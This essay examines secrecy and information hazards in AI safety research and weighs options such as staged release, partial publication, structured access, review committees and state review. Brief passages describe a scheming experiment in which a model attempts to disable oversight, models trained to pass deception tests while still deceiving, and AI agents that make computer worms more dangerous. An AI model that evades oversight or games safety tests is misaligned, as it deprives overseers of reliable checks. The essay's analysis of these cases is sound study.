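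Funders have good reasons not to publicly name the applicants they refuse or explain each refusal. Naming an applicant could damage their reputation on the basis of a guess, and explaining why a project was hazardous might draw attention to the hazard. But a fund could publish the number of refusals for each main reason without identifying anyone. Outsiders would then know whether fear of capabilities externalities excludes one applicant in 10 or one in 1,000. At present they can't tell how much good research this fear prevents, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether to improve the proposal or find someone to vouch for them.

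A funder that is unsure about an applicant could attach conditions to the grant, such as storing sensitive results securely or returning unspent money if the project's purpose changes. The dispute over Epoch shows why these conditions should be in writing. Barnett said that, as far as he knew, his grant contained no rule about slowing AI down, and his critics were left to argue about what donors had assumed. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI over FrontierMath had a similar weakness because it was verbal.

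Shorter grants would also let a funder reconsider when an organisation's leaders change their minds. In 2023 Epoch asked for enough money to last more than two years, which is a long time in AI. But an organisation that has to reapply every six months will find it harder to hire people, and may avoid conclusions that its funder would dislike. For a group whose job is to report accurately on AI progress, that could be worse than having an employee occasionally leave to start a company.

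## What does a closed circle cost safety research?

A closed circle mainly deprives safety research of criticism and contributors. When people keep an idea secret, outsiders can't tell them it is wrong or already known, and can't build on it. Secrecy can also give status to anyone who claims to have dangerous knowledge, and it can let leaders avoid explaining their decisions. Most of the evidence for these harms comes from people's memories of working under secrecy rules. Safety research is also insular for reasons unrelated to secrecy, so more openness about hazards would solve only part of the problem.

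### Ideas that nobody checks

In August 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued that people in AI safety were much too quick to call ideas hazardous. He had favoured secrecy until he saw how it worked in practice. He still thought that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet about it.

Millidge had often heard people call an idea of theirs extremely hazardous. Many times, when he later learned what the idea was, it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. He thought this mistake was easy to make, because someone who considers an idea dangerous won't develop it and so sees little point in a long search for earlier work. They also won't test it, because testing would be capabilities research, which their colleagues often look down on. So they never find out that the idea fails,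 and they come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to have. Researchers also seldom publish failed experiments, so several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned an idea that looks new.

Suppose 50 safety researchers each think of a way to speed up training, and only one of the ideas works. If they all keep quiet, they protect one real discovery, but the other 49 researchers still wrongly believe that their ideas work. Secrecy could still be worthwhile if the discovery is dangerous enough. But the 49 may plan their research around their mistake, or urge others to be more secretive because of it.

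### Four conditions for calling an idea hazardous

Millidge wanted people to call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it met four conditions. The idea must advance capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and it must work on real systems at scale. It must also be new to machine-learning researchers and have no implications for safety.

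Ana's earlier example shows how these conditions would work. Her method for tracing a network's misbehaviour might also make training cheaper. The table compares what she knows at the start with what she would know if tests on large models later showed a 90% saving.

| Condition | At the start | After the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper | Unknown | Met |
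| Works on real systems at scale | Unknown | Met |
| Not already known to machine-learning researchers | Unknown until she searches the literature | Met, if she finds nothing |
| Has no implications for safety | Not met | Not met |

Conjecture's policy made Ana's project secret from the start. Under Millidge's conditions, she could discuss it openly and might learn within days that someone had already tried it. But she could also publish it after the tests, because it would still help researchers find the causes of misbehaviour. Taken literally, the last condition lets even a small use for safety outweigh any gain in capabilities, so a group would do better to estimate the size of both.

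Another alignment researcher objected to the condition that an idea must work at scale. He compared current AI to aeroplanes and a more powerful kind of AI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. Rocket fuel would be real progress towards the rocket but wouldn't make any aeroplane fly better. He thought the most hazardous AI research was theoretical neuroscience, where each finding may do nothing impressive until researchers have the others. He would ask whether capabilities researchers were likely to find and publish the idea before very powerful AI arrived, rather than ask for proof at scale. If they were, a safety researcher could often wait for them to publish it and work on something else, and would lose nothing if the idea turned out to be wrong.

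He also thought the hazard depended on who was speaking. People constantly claim to know what the next big change in AI will be, and hardly anyone listens, so a stranger who does this causes little harm even if the claim is true. A famous researcher who makes the same claim in a conference speech might persuade a company to try the idea. On this view, closed circles may worry about the wrong people, since they tend to trust well-known researchers more than newcomers.

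Millidge's conditions are better for deciding whether to keep something secret for years than for deciding what to do in the first few weeks. Ana can't show that her method works at scale without large experiments, which few safety groups can afford. She could reasonably keep the details within a small group while she searches the literature and runs cheap tests, as long as the group sets a date to reconsider.

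### Status and authority

Claiming to have a hazardous idea makes a person look clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim while the idea is secret. Millidge compared such an idea to an asset that investors can't bet against, so its price stays too high. Researchers exaggerate published results too, but other people can examine those results and point out the exaggeration.

He had also seen access to secrets become a sign of rank within organisations. Some people even discouraged others from sharing already published papers on capabilities, which did nothing to contain the information and left alignment researchers knowing less about the systems they hoped to make safe.

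Leaders could also use secrecy to protect themselves. A manager might say the reasons for a decision are too hazardous to share, so staff can't question it. Employees who have each noticed bad behaviour might never compare what they saw, because they have been told not to discuss a project. Millidge presented this as a danger but gave no actual cases. An organisation can reduce the danger by letting staff discuss how people behave without describing their research, since a complaint about a manager rarely requires explaining a training method. It could also give someone who doesn't report to the manager access to the secret.

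### Whether a small circle can find the answers

Closure does more harm when it shuts out people who would have made important discoveries, and Millidge thought it very unlikely that the people inside the circle would make most such discoveries themselves. Einstein was a patent clerk in Switzerland when he made his first great discoveries, and he could not have made them if physicists had shared their research only among professors at a few elite universities. Most people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 were not recognised experts that year, when an image classifier called AlexNet showed how well deep networks could work. Millidge expected alignment to need many people too, partly because somebody has to build the software for monitoring and testing AI systems.

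In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum discussion of Millidge's argument, one participant replied that scientific fields often depend on a few compact ideas, which a small group can find and many others can then work out the consequences of. Another gave the example of Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Shannon showed that engineers could measure any message and the capacity of any channel in the same unit, the bit. The inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, had worried that a rival laboratory would beat them, but this participant knew of no one who had been close to Shannon's main results.

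Others doubted that Shannon had made much practical difference. One example was error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. Shannon's defender said the first efficient code came from Shannon's officemate, only a few years after the theory. A critic replied that such codes were of little use before digital computers, which had only just appeared, and that engineers could soon have worked one out by hand. Another critic thought putting an idea into practice was usually the hard part. In deep learning, for example, more data and computing power had brought large gains while the theory lagged behind.

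Even if alignment is like information theory, Shannon's example doesn't help a group choose its members. His theory reportedly surprised almost everyone, so a committee could hardly have known in advance to admit him. At most, his example shows that a field may need only a few people to find its central ideas. Those people may be outsiders, and they need access to earlier research before anyone knows how good they are.

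### Insularity for other reasons

Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety describes some of the same harms, arguing that ideas get too little scrutiny, research crowds into a few topics, and some academics distrust the results. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

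The article's main example of crowding is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual mechanisms inside a network. Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in the field misguided and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored the main academic conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. Millidge saw people make a similar mistake with secret ideas, but these newcomers were sharing their work, so secrecy can't be the main reason they kept rediscovering old methods.

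The article mostly attributes the closed circle to speed, habit and shared funders. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. None of these reasons concerns information hazards. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which seems a long time to someone who expects AGI within two years.

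A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. People avoided some projects because they didn't expect to get permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Communications teams also worried about helping competitors. This motive is commercial, but it can lead a company to withhold the same findings as a rule about capabilities hazards would.

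Some readers of Transformer disputed the criticism. One thought it was a few years out of date, because training programmes now try to recruit people from outside the old circles, and one advertises on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another said that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tried hard to involve academics, including through a £15 million grant programme. They didn't provide evidence, but someone could easily check the claim about MATS by counting its participants' papers.

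A community can also be close-knit while doing much of its work in public. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, found that people concerned about AI risk sustain a shared culture through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Anyone can read the forums, but newcomers may find that people there rarely explain the assumptions they share.

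Contact with neighbouring fields may depend on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped the links between researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. The shortest chain of links between an author in one field and an author in the other included one of the best-connected 1% of authors in 58% of cases. Removing 100 of the best-connected authors from the map sharply reduced connections between the fields. Ideas also spread through reading, which the map can miss. But if a closed group recruits one of these people and stops them from discussing their work, many other researchers may lose their link to the other field.

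### Criticism of published research

Publication gives outsiders the details they need for useful criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. In one experiment, researchers told a model that nothing mattered except its goal, then tested whether it would disable an oversight mechanism. Readers can judge how much that instruction influenced the result only because the researchers published it. Someone who heard only that a model had tried to escape oversight would probably be more alarmed, and would have less basis for questioning the claim.

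Summerfield and colleagues compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe who saw a swan and signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to succeed with his own chimpanzee, recorded every session and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. His negative results led funders to abandon the field. The earlier researchers had made their mistakes in public, with plenty of press attention, and an insider found the error. A closed group might therefore catch its own mistakes if it keeps good records and has a member willing to look for them, but Terrace's results could end other people's projects only because he published them.

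Navaie tried to measure how often alignment research receives independent checks. He read ten published papers, including four on RLHF and three on testing models for harmful behaviour. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit, or another team's attempt to disprove its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported on worst cases or deliberate attacks.

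The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with an independent check is 0 to 27.8%. If a quarter of all alignment papers had one, a random sample of ten would include none about 6% of the time. Independent checks are probably uncommon by this measure, but ten papers are too few to tell whether the true figure is 1% or 20%. Navaie also judged all ten papers himself, so nobody knows whether another reader would have agreed. He was preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second reader.

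The measure is a bigger problem, because a paper usually appears before anyone else has tried to replicate it and so can hardly cite the replication. To find out how often other teams check alignment research, someone would have to follow each paper for several years after publication and compare the replication rate with that of other machine-learning research, where Navaie thinks independent replications are also uncommon. All ten papers were public, so the pilot can't show whether secrecy makes checks rarer.

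In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie wrote that independent verification scored near zero in all four areas he covered. But his figures average 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of those areas. The discrepancy may not matter much, because a paper could score 1 for strong checks by its own team.

### Unclear rules in biosecurity

People trying to prevent engineered pandemics have to decide what is safe to discuss, because details about pathogens could help someone make a weapon. One member of effective altruism's biosecurity community wrote that even senior professionals disagreed about what was hazardous, so newcomers couldn't learn the limits by watching them. Senior people also struggled to tell a newcomer what was wrong with an idea without spreading it further. Open Philanthropy effectively controlled who could run programmes for newcomers, and its staff were unusually cautious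 and too busy to explain their reasoning to many people individually.

One biosecurity researcher said some newcomers had fixated on a few ideas that everyone considered safe to think about, such as protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Even some experienced people seemed reluctant to explore other defences. A vague rule can therefore discourage work on ideas that nobody has judged dangerous.

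Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade others. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last only about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year. A government would want to know what threat could justify this, but the people asking for the money may be unwilling to describe it. One professor who was sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

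A biosecurity grant-maker at another organisation agreed that information hazards made discussion difficult, but thought there were many other causes. The grant-maker's own organisation shared little partly because publishing took time, might affect its relationships with donors, and could bring bad publicity. The grant-maker expected these obstacles to be easier to overcome than information hazards, and thought the field could openly discuss safer questions, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

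These accounts come from one forum post and its comments, so they don't show how common the problem is. The post also contrasted biosecurity with the lively public discussion of AI alignment, which suggests that AI safety had mostly avoided the problem. Biosecurity may have to accept more of these drawbacks, since a recipe for a pathogen could help a single attacker do enormous damage. But AI safety groups could cause the same confusion if they expected newcomers to avoid hazardous subjects without telling them which ones.

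### Whether trusted readers can replace public criticism

Defenders of closed circles can answer that privacy has benefits too, and that trusted readers can provide much of the missing criticism. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares's proposed network of safety organisations would let them get comments from people outside MIRI. Millidge thought such a group would soon get more requests than it could handle, and its members would still produce only a minority of the insights alignment needs.

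How well a few readers can replace the public depends on how likely each is to notice a mistake. Suppose 200 people read a published argument, and each has a 2% chance of spotting its flaw. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 98%, compared with 18% for a private group of ten similar readers. But if the ten are specialists who read closely and each have a 20% chance, the figure rises to 89%. Many papers and forum posts never get 200 readers, so a few careful colleagues may catch routine errors better than publication would.

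This calculation assumes that each reader's chance of noticing the flaw is independent of the others'. If the flaw is an assumption that all ten share, they may all miss it, and adding ten more people who think the same way won't help much. The same is true if noticing the flaw requires expertise that nobody in the group has. A closed group that wants better criticism should therefore sometimes show its work to a specialist from another field, who may be someone it would normally consider an outsider.

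A network also needs other organisations to join. Conjecture published its policy partly to encourage others to adopt similar rules, and later said that many had expressed support but none had publicly committed. Without common rules, researchers at two organisations would have to agree on who may see each idea before discussing it. Many would probably ask a colleague at their own organisation instead, who is more likely to share their assumptions.

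## How can information be limited without excluding people?

A safety group can withhold a hazardous result and still accept help from strangers. For example, it can publish the result later, leave out the part that would help an AI developer, or let people study a model without receiving a copy. It can also choose problems that are unlikely to produce hazardous results. Researchers have tried most of these measures, though mainly to prevent misuse. There is little evidence about how well any of them slows the building of more capable AI.

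| Measure | What people withhold, and from whom | For how long | Who decides | What outsiders can check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each result | Risky results, from all but a few trusted readers | Until the researchers decide to publish | The researchers | Whatever they publish | In informal use |
| Staged release | The most capable versions, from the public | Usually months | The developer | The method and the weaker versions | Tried |
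| Partial publication | Code, weights or certain details, from all readers | Often indefinitely | The researchers | The main argument, but not every experiment | Common |
| Vetted or structured access | Sensitive material, from people without approval | As long as the owner chooses | The owner | Approved outsiders can test the claims | Tried |
| Choosing safer problems | Nothing | Not applicable | Researchers and funders | Everything they publish | In informal use |
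| Review committee | Anything from a few details to a whole result | Until a set date or event | At least three people, usually including an outside expert | Who restricted what kind of material, and until when | Proposed |
| State review | Whatever officials forbid, from the public | Until officials allow it | Officials | Often very little | Law for some nuclear and patent information, proposed for AI |

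### Judging each result before publication

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that no single rule could determine what interpretability researchers should publish. They advised researchers to weigh how much each result would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities. They proposed that researchers first show the riskier results to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

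Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability research could help capabilities. A researcher might find a more efficient design while trying to make a network easier to understand. Someone else might get an idea from the research, as the creators of H3 did from induction heads. Developers might also use interpretability tools to find out sooner whether a change to a model has worked. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more efficient. But they thought this might only be because the tools were still poor, and they expected better ones to help both alignment and capabilities.

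They worried most about the most fundamental results, because a general insight into neural networks could change how developers design or train them. They thought methods for detecting something inside a model were less risky, and that new examples of a known mechanism carried very little risk. They also expected a few results to do most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results can't conclude that a major one will be safe too.

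A researcher can also choose how many people to tell. Hobbhahn and Chan's options ranged from a private document to a conference paper, with an alignment forum post and a preprint in between. They thought a small community of alignment researchers provided most of the direct benefit to alignment, so a forum post might achieve much of what a conference paper would. But newcomers rarely see private documents, and academics seldom count forum posts as research. A forum post can also spread far beyond its intended readers on social media.

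Hobbhahn and Chan had another reason for holding some results back. If developers know every test for deception, they may train a model until it passes, and the model may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Safety researchers might therefore keep a few tests private, which can be worthwhile even if publishing them wouldn't advance capabilities.

The main weakness of judging each result is that researchers have to assess their own work. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that anyone unsure should ask somebody more senior, but this is harder for people without contacts in the field. They also told beginners not to worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to cause great harm. The experts they consulted disagreed about how careful established researchers should be. One wanted to publish almost all interpretability research. Another wanted the field to set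 up confidentiality agreements early, even if they relied on honour, so that researchers would not lose time arranging them after an important discovery.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe developed a more general way to judge publication, though only for deliberate misuse. They compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Neither group gains much from a discovery it would have made itself or can't apply. Defenders also need a solution that works and that they can put in place cheaply.

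Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because attackers may well find it on their own and the software's maker can fix it quickly. Publication was less favourable to defenders in 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, and building managers around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Publishing nuclear weapons research would help defenders even less, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people build a better bomb shelter.

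Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits were often more like flaws in locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, which can be updated. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with an update. A company could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to monitor its calls, pay for a lot of computation and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When researchers removed the fake articles that Grover's detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

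Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the rules for disclosing software flaws. The usual delay before disclosure, often about a month, gives the software's maker time to write a fix, but it helps little if no fix is possible. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count other benefits, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, which could still justify publication.

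They also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This would stop ten groups from each publishing because they expect the other nine to. But it can lead one cautious group to withhold a result that everyone else then publishes, so the group gives up its contribution without protecting anyone. The question is most useful when groups can coordinate.

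The same comparison works less well for acceleration. Companies that build AI would take the place of attackers, and safety researchers the place of defenders. But the two groups often work at the same company, and safety staff who read a paper may pass it to colleagues who train models. There is also no equivalent of a software fix, because no update can cancel the effect of a cheaper training method. A paper that speeds up AI development would have to help safety researchers enough to make up for the time they lose.

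### Delay and staged release

A group can use a delay to study a result, prepare defences or wait for the danger to pass. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 and released smaller versions first. It called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them also criticised OpenAI for delaying the full release by several months, when disclosure of software flaws was often delayed by only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to them to develop protections. OpenAI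 released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019.

The students' success is evidence that withholding weights gives only brief protection once a developer has described its method. It doesn't show that they could have invented GPT-2 themselves. If OpenAI had kept the method secret too, copying the model might have taken much longer, but other researchers would have had much less to examine. It's also unclear whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

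Delaying publication slows capabilities only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Suppose a safety group holds back a training method for six months. If an AI company would have found it after two months, the delay slows capabilities by only two months but may deprive other safety researchers of the result for up to six. The delay would slow capabilities by the full six months if the company would have needed two years.

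A delay also needs an end date, or it can become permanent because nobody reviews it. Instead of a date, the group could choose an event that would trigger publication, such as another team announcing the same finding. It can tell outsiders that it is withholding something and when it will reconsider, so they can at least check whether it keeps its word.

### Publishing findings without code or details

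Withholding different parts of a study affects different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought trained weights were most useful to people who can't afford to train a model. Withholding code affects less capable readers more, because experts can often write their own from the paper.

Leaving out code is a poor defence against acceleration because a large AI company has engineers who can rebuild an experiment, while an independent safety researcher may not have the time. Suppose rebuilding takes 200 hours. A company could assign five engineers and finish in a week, but a graduate student with ten hours a week to spare would need 20 weeks. The longer delay would fall on the student, who might have found a mistake.

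A group worried about accelerating AI development should usually publish the code and leave out the hazardous idea, if it can separate the two. For example, a paper on detecting deception could include everything needed to run the detector but omit a remark about making training cheaper. This works only if readers are unlikely to work out the missing idea from the rest. The group should also say that it left something out, because readers who notice an unexplained gap may suspect it of hiding weak results.

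Many groups leave out material anyway. Of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot, only one met his standard for transparency and disclosure. Researchers may have left things out to save time or protect commercial secrets. If such omissions are common, a reader who finds the code missing can't assume the researchers saw a hazard. A short statement of the reason would help.

### Vetted and structured access

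A group can let some outsiders examine sensitive material without publishing it. It might send a copy to people it has vetted, as Grover's team did when it emailed weights to researchers. Structured access gives the group more control because outsiders never receive a copy. Instead, they might send questions to a model over the internet, or write a test for the group to run on its own computers and receive the scores.

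Structured access works better for models and tools than for ideas. A group can stop someone from using its model by closing their account, but it can't make them forget a training method they have learned. The group could let a visitor test whether the method works without explaining it, but then the visitor couldn't say much about why it works or whether it is safe. The group also has to limit how many questions people can ask its model, because someone who asks enough may be able to imitate it.

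*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) is a recent example of combining these measures. A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. The researchers published their evidence that AI could make worms more dangerous, but removed some details that might help someone build one. In deciding what to remove, they considered how much other researchers needed each detail to understand the threat.

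Before releasing the paper, the research team consulted its university and told several parts of the Canadian government about the threat. Only the team could use the code, configurations and experimental data, under the university's oversight. The team was working with the university on a process for other researchers to request access for defensive work, subject to vetting and an agreement on how they would use the material. It also planned to publish its test environment and describe its containment practices, so that people without access could study defences.

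Under this plan, a researcher whom nobody on the team knows could apply for access. Whether strangers could get it would depend on how the university vets applicants. If it requires a reference from somebody the team already trusts, it will exclude many of the same people as a closed circle would. It could instead ask applicants what they want to study, where they will keep the material, and which institution will take responsibility if they misuse it. Independent researchers would still struggle to meet the last requirement unless a university or nonprofit agreed to host them.

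The paper is about misuse, and its arrangements would be harder to apply to acceleration. A vetting committee can recognise an applicant with no defensive purpose, but it would have more trouble judging a safety researcher at an AI company who has a good reason to see the material and might later use it to improve a model. Some companies have the opposite problem of how to let outside assessors see their systems, and a few have promised embedded evaluators nearly the same access as staff.

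### Choosing problems that produce fewer hazards

Some researchers would rather avoid producing hazardous results than decide what to do with them. One of the experts Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought it was often better not to do research that is too risky to publish. Another thought that the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it, and wanted interpretability researchers to be rewarded for understanding models instead of improving the models' scores. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without giving them a better understanding of the model.

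Researchers can often guess which problems are safer. Many ways of making a network more interpretable, such as forcing it to pass information through a narrow channel, also make it worse at its task. A developer who cares only about performance therefore has little reason to copy them. Tools for editing what a model has learned are one exception, because they can make it both easier to control and more useful. A funder can encourage safer choices through the conditions on its grants, without judging applicants' character.

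Avoiding safety research that could also advance capabilities leaves outsiders free to read, criticise and join the remaining work. But it can steer people away from the research that would help most. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that better interpretability tools will help both alignment and capabilities, a field that avoids all such research will be left with tools that do little for either. Capabilities researchers will also continue to study the avoided problems, and may make the same discoveries without looking for their uses in safety.

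The case for choosing a different problem is strongest when two projects would help safety about equally, but one would also give developers a cheaper way to train models. A researcher then loses little by doing the other. Researchers can compare the projects before they start, when nobody has a discovery to protect or a career that depends on publishing it.

### Why one person should not decide alone

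When several people know a hazardous result, one of them may wrongly decide to release it, even if they all mean well. If ten people know it and each independently has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the general case in which several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. Somebody will take the action more often than is best, because the person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. The paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give more weight to the group's judgement.

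Requiring any two of the ten people to support a release reduces the chance of a wrong release from 65% to 26%, and requiring a majority reduces it to about 0.01%. The real improvement will be smaller if the ten people all share the same wrong belief about the result.

Requiring everyone to agree, as Conjecture's rule for opening secret projects does, creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to the release of a harmless result, the group has a 65% chance of withholding it. A majority vote protects against both mistakes. Even with three people who are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

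*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. A majority can be wrong, and people have sometimes done good by acting without permission. For example, a researcher might publish evidence that their employer's product is dangerous. A rule for shared decisions should therefore let people challenge a restriction, and should not let managers use it to hide misconduct.

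### Navaie's procedure

Navaie proposed a detailed way to make these decisions jointly. Researchers would choose from four levels of disclosure:

- **L0:** The researchers publish their code, evaluation method and overall results, along with any data the law allows.
- **L1:** They publish the work but remove sensitive parts, such as certain prompts, weights or details of an attack, and record why.
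- **L2:** They share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, such as people trying to replicate the result.
- **L3:** They announce that they are withholding something and explain why, then release it when the risk falls or protections exist.

Navaie compared this to how drug companies can keep their manufacturing methods private but publish the plans and results of clinical trials. Outsiders can then check whether a drug works without learning how to make it. The comparison is weaker when the evidence and the hazardous method are the same. For example, if researchers claim that a discovery about training makes a model safer, they can't give readers much evidence without describing the discovery.

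A committee would approve each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study, and an external expert in the subject. If the subject involved proprietary knowledge, an organisation could use its own safety team in place of the external expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risks. For claims that could justify releasing a system or making policy, Navaie wanted a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research.

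The committee would have to give its reasons in five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is and how large it would be.
3. Whether the researchers could reduce the risk by removing details or sharing the material only with vetted people.
4. Which level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
5. The date or event that will lead it to reconsider.

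If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction. The people who want secrecy therefore have to justify it, whereas under Conjecture's three levels a new project that might advance capabilities was secret by default. The committee would also publish a short record with the level, the type of material, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee isn't independent, or that the restriction wasn't lifted after the review date. A new committee would then decide, and at least half of its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

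This procedure deals with several of the problems that Millidge saw in secret research. A researcher who claimed that an idea was dangerous would have to persuade someone from another organisation, who might know that the idea had already been published or didn't work. Managers could not avoid all questions by calling something an "infohazard", because the public could see how many restrictions they had approved and for how long.

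But the committee would have to show the hazardous material to at least one more person. For most results, a careful outside reviewer will probably catch enough mistakes to justify this. It would be harder to justify for an idea that one person could take to a rival and use immediately. The public record could also create an attention hazard, since a developer who reads that a respected laboratory is withholding something about training data has learned where to look. The committee might reduce this risk by describing the material more broadly, but that would make the decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

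Navaie called his code a proposal, not a tested intervention, and his audit of eight papers didn't test the committee. He expected groups to hesitate to adopt the code alone, because they would take on the extra work of documentation and review while their competitors moved faster. Conferences and funders could reduce this disadvantage by requiring everyone to follow the code. A funder could start with a small trial in which some projects use the committee and others decide as they do now, then compare how long the two sets of projects take to publish and how many restrictions they lift on time.

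### Review by the state

A government could also review research before publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this among 28 possible ways to check that countries are obeying an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Organisations doing high-risk research would submit their results to inspectors, who might use automated tools to look for banned work. Scher works at MIRI, which had earlier chosen to keep its own research private.

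He cited two American laws as precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, from the moment someone produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop publication of patent applications that affect national security. A law like the Atomic Energy Act needs a clear definition of the forbidden subject, while one like the Invention Secrecy Act requires officials to judge individual cases.

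Both approaches would be hard to apply to AI safety research. Weapon design is a fairly narrow subject, but a method for speeding up training could appear in a paper about interpretability, statistics or computer chips. Officials who judged cases individually would have to predict how other people might use each result, which Scher recognised as inherently difficult. AI researchers often share code publicly while they work, so a review just before publication might come too late unless they changed this habit.

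Most of the papers that reviewers block could be harmless. Suppose they review 10,000 papers a year, of which 100 are hazardous. If they block 90 of the hazardous papers and 5% of the harmless ones, or 495, then about 85% of the blocked papers are harmless. A second review could release many of these, but it would take time, and small research groups would be less able than large companies to pay lawyers or wait for a decision.

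Scher also warned that governments could use such powers for political repression, suppress legitimate research or leak the secrets they collected. State review might slow people who obey the law without stopping those who work in secret. He cited an estimate that about half of the new methods used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knew of no way to find every group of chips that small.

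The advantage of state review over the other measures is that it applies to companies that would never agree to restrict themselves. This matters more for capabilities research than for safety research, because companies produce most of the results that could speed up AI. A government that reviewed only the work of safety groups would slow them down without restricting the main source of AI progress.

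### One finding under each measure

Imagine four researchers at a nonprofit study how language models change during training. They find an early measurement that predicts which attention heads will later help a model conceal information. Developers could use it to catch the problem before they finish training. The researchers also notice that many of the other heads hardly change after the measurement, so a developer might save computation by no longer updating them. They haven't tested this. Suppose it would work, and AI companies would otherwise discover it in a year.

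| Measure | When companies could start using the idea | What other safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Immediately | The full result immediately |
| Judge the result and show it to ten trusted people | After a year, if nobody leaks it and the team doesn't publish | Nothing, apart from those ten |
| Delay publication by six months | After six months | The full result six months late |
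| Publish without code | Within weeks | The result immediately, but they need longer to check it |
| Leave out the observation about the other heads | When a reader notices it | Most of the result immediately |
| Run outsiders' tests on the team's computers | After a year, unless a tester works it out | Evidence about whether the measurement works |
| Study a different problem | After a year | The results of the other project |
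| Use Navaie's committee | Depends on the level it chooses | Depends on the level, but they know that a restriction exists |
| Submit the paper to the state | Immediately if officials miss the idea, or after a year if they ban the paper | Everything or nothing, after a wait |

If the team leaves out the observation, safety researchers will still get the measurement, and companies might not think of the cheaper training method for months. But anyone who repeats the experiment and records all the heads will see that most of them barely change. The team could test how obvious the method is by giving the edited paper to two colleagues who don't know about the observation and asking what they would try next. If both suggest the cheaper method, leaving out the observation won't achieve much, and the team will have to choose between publishing everything and delaying the whole paper.

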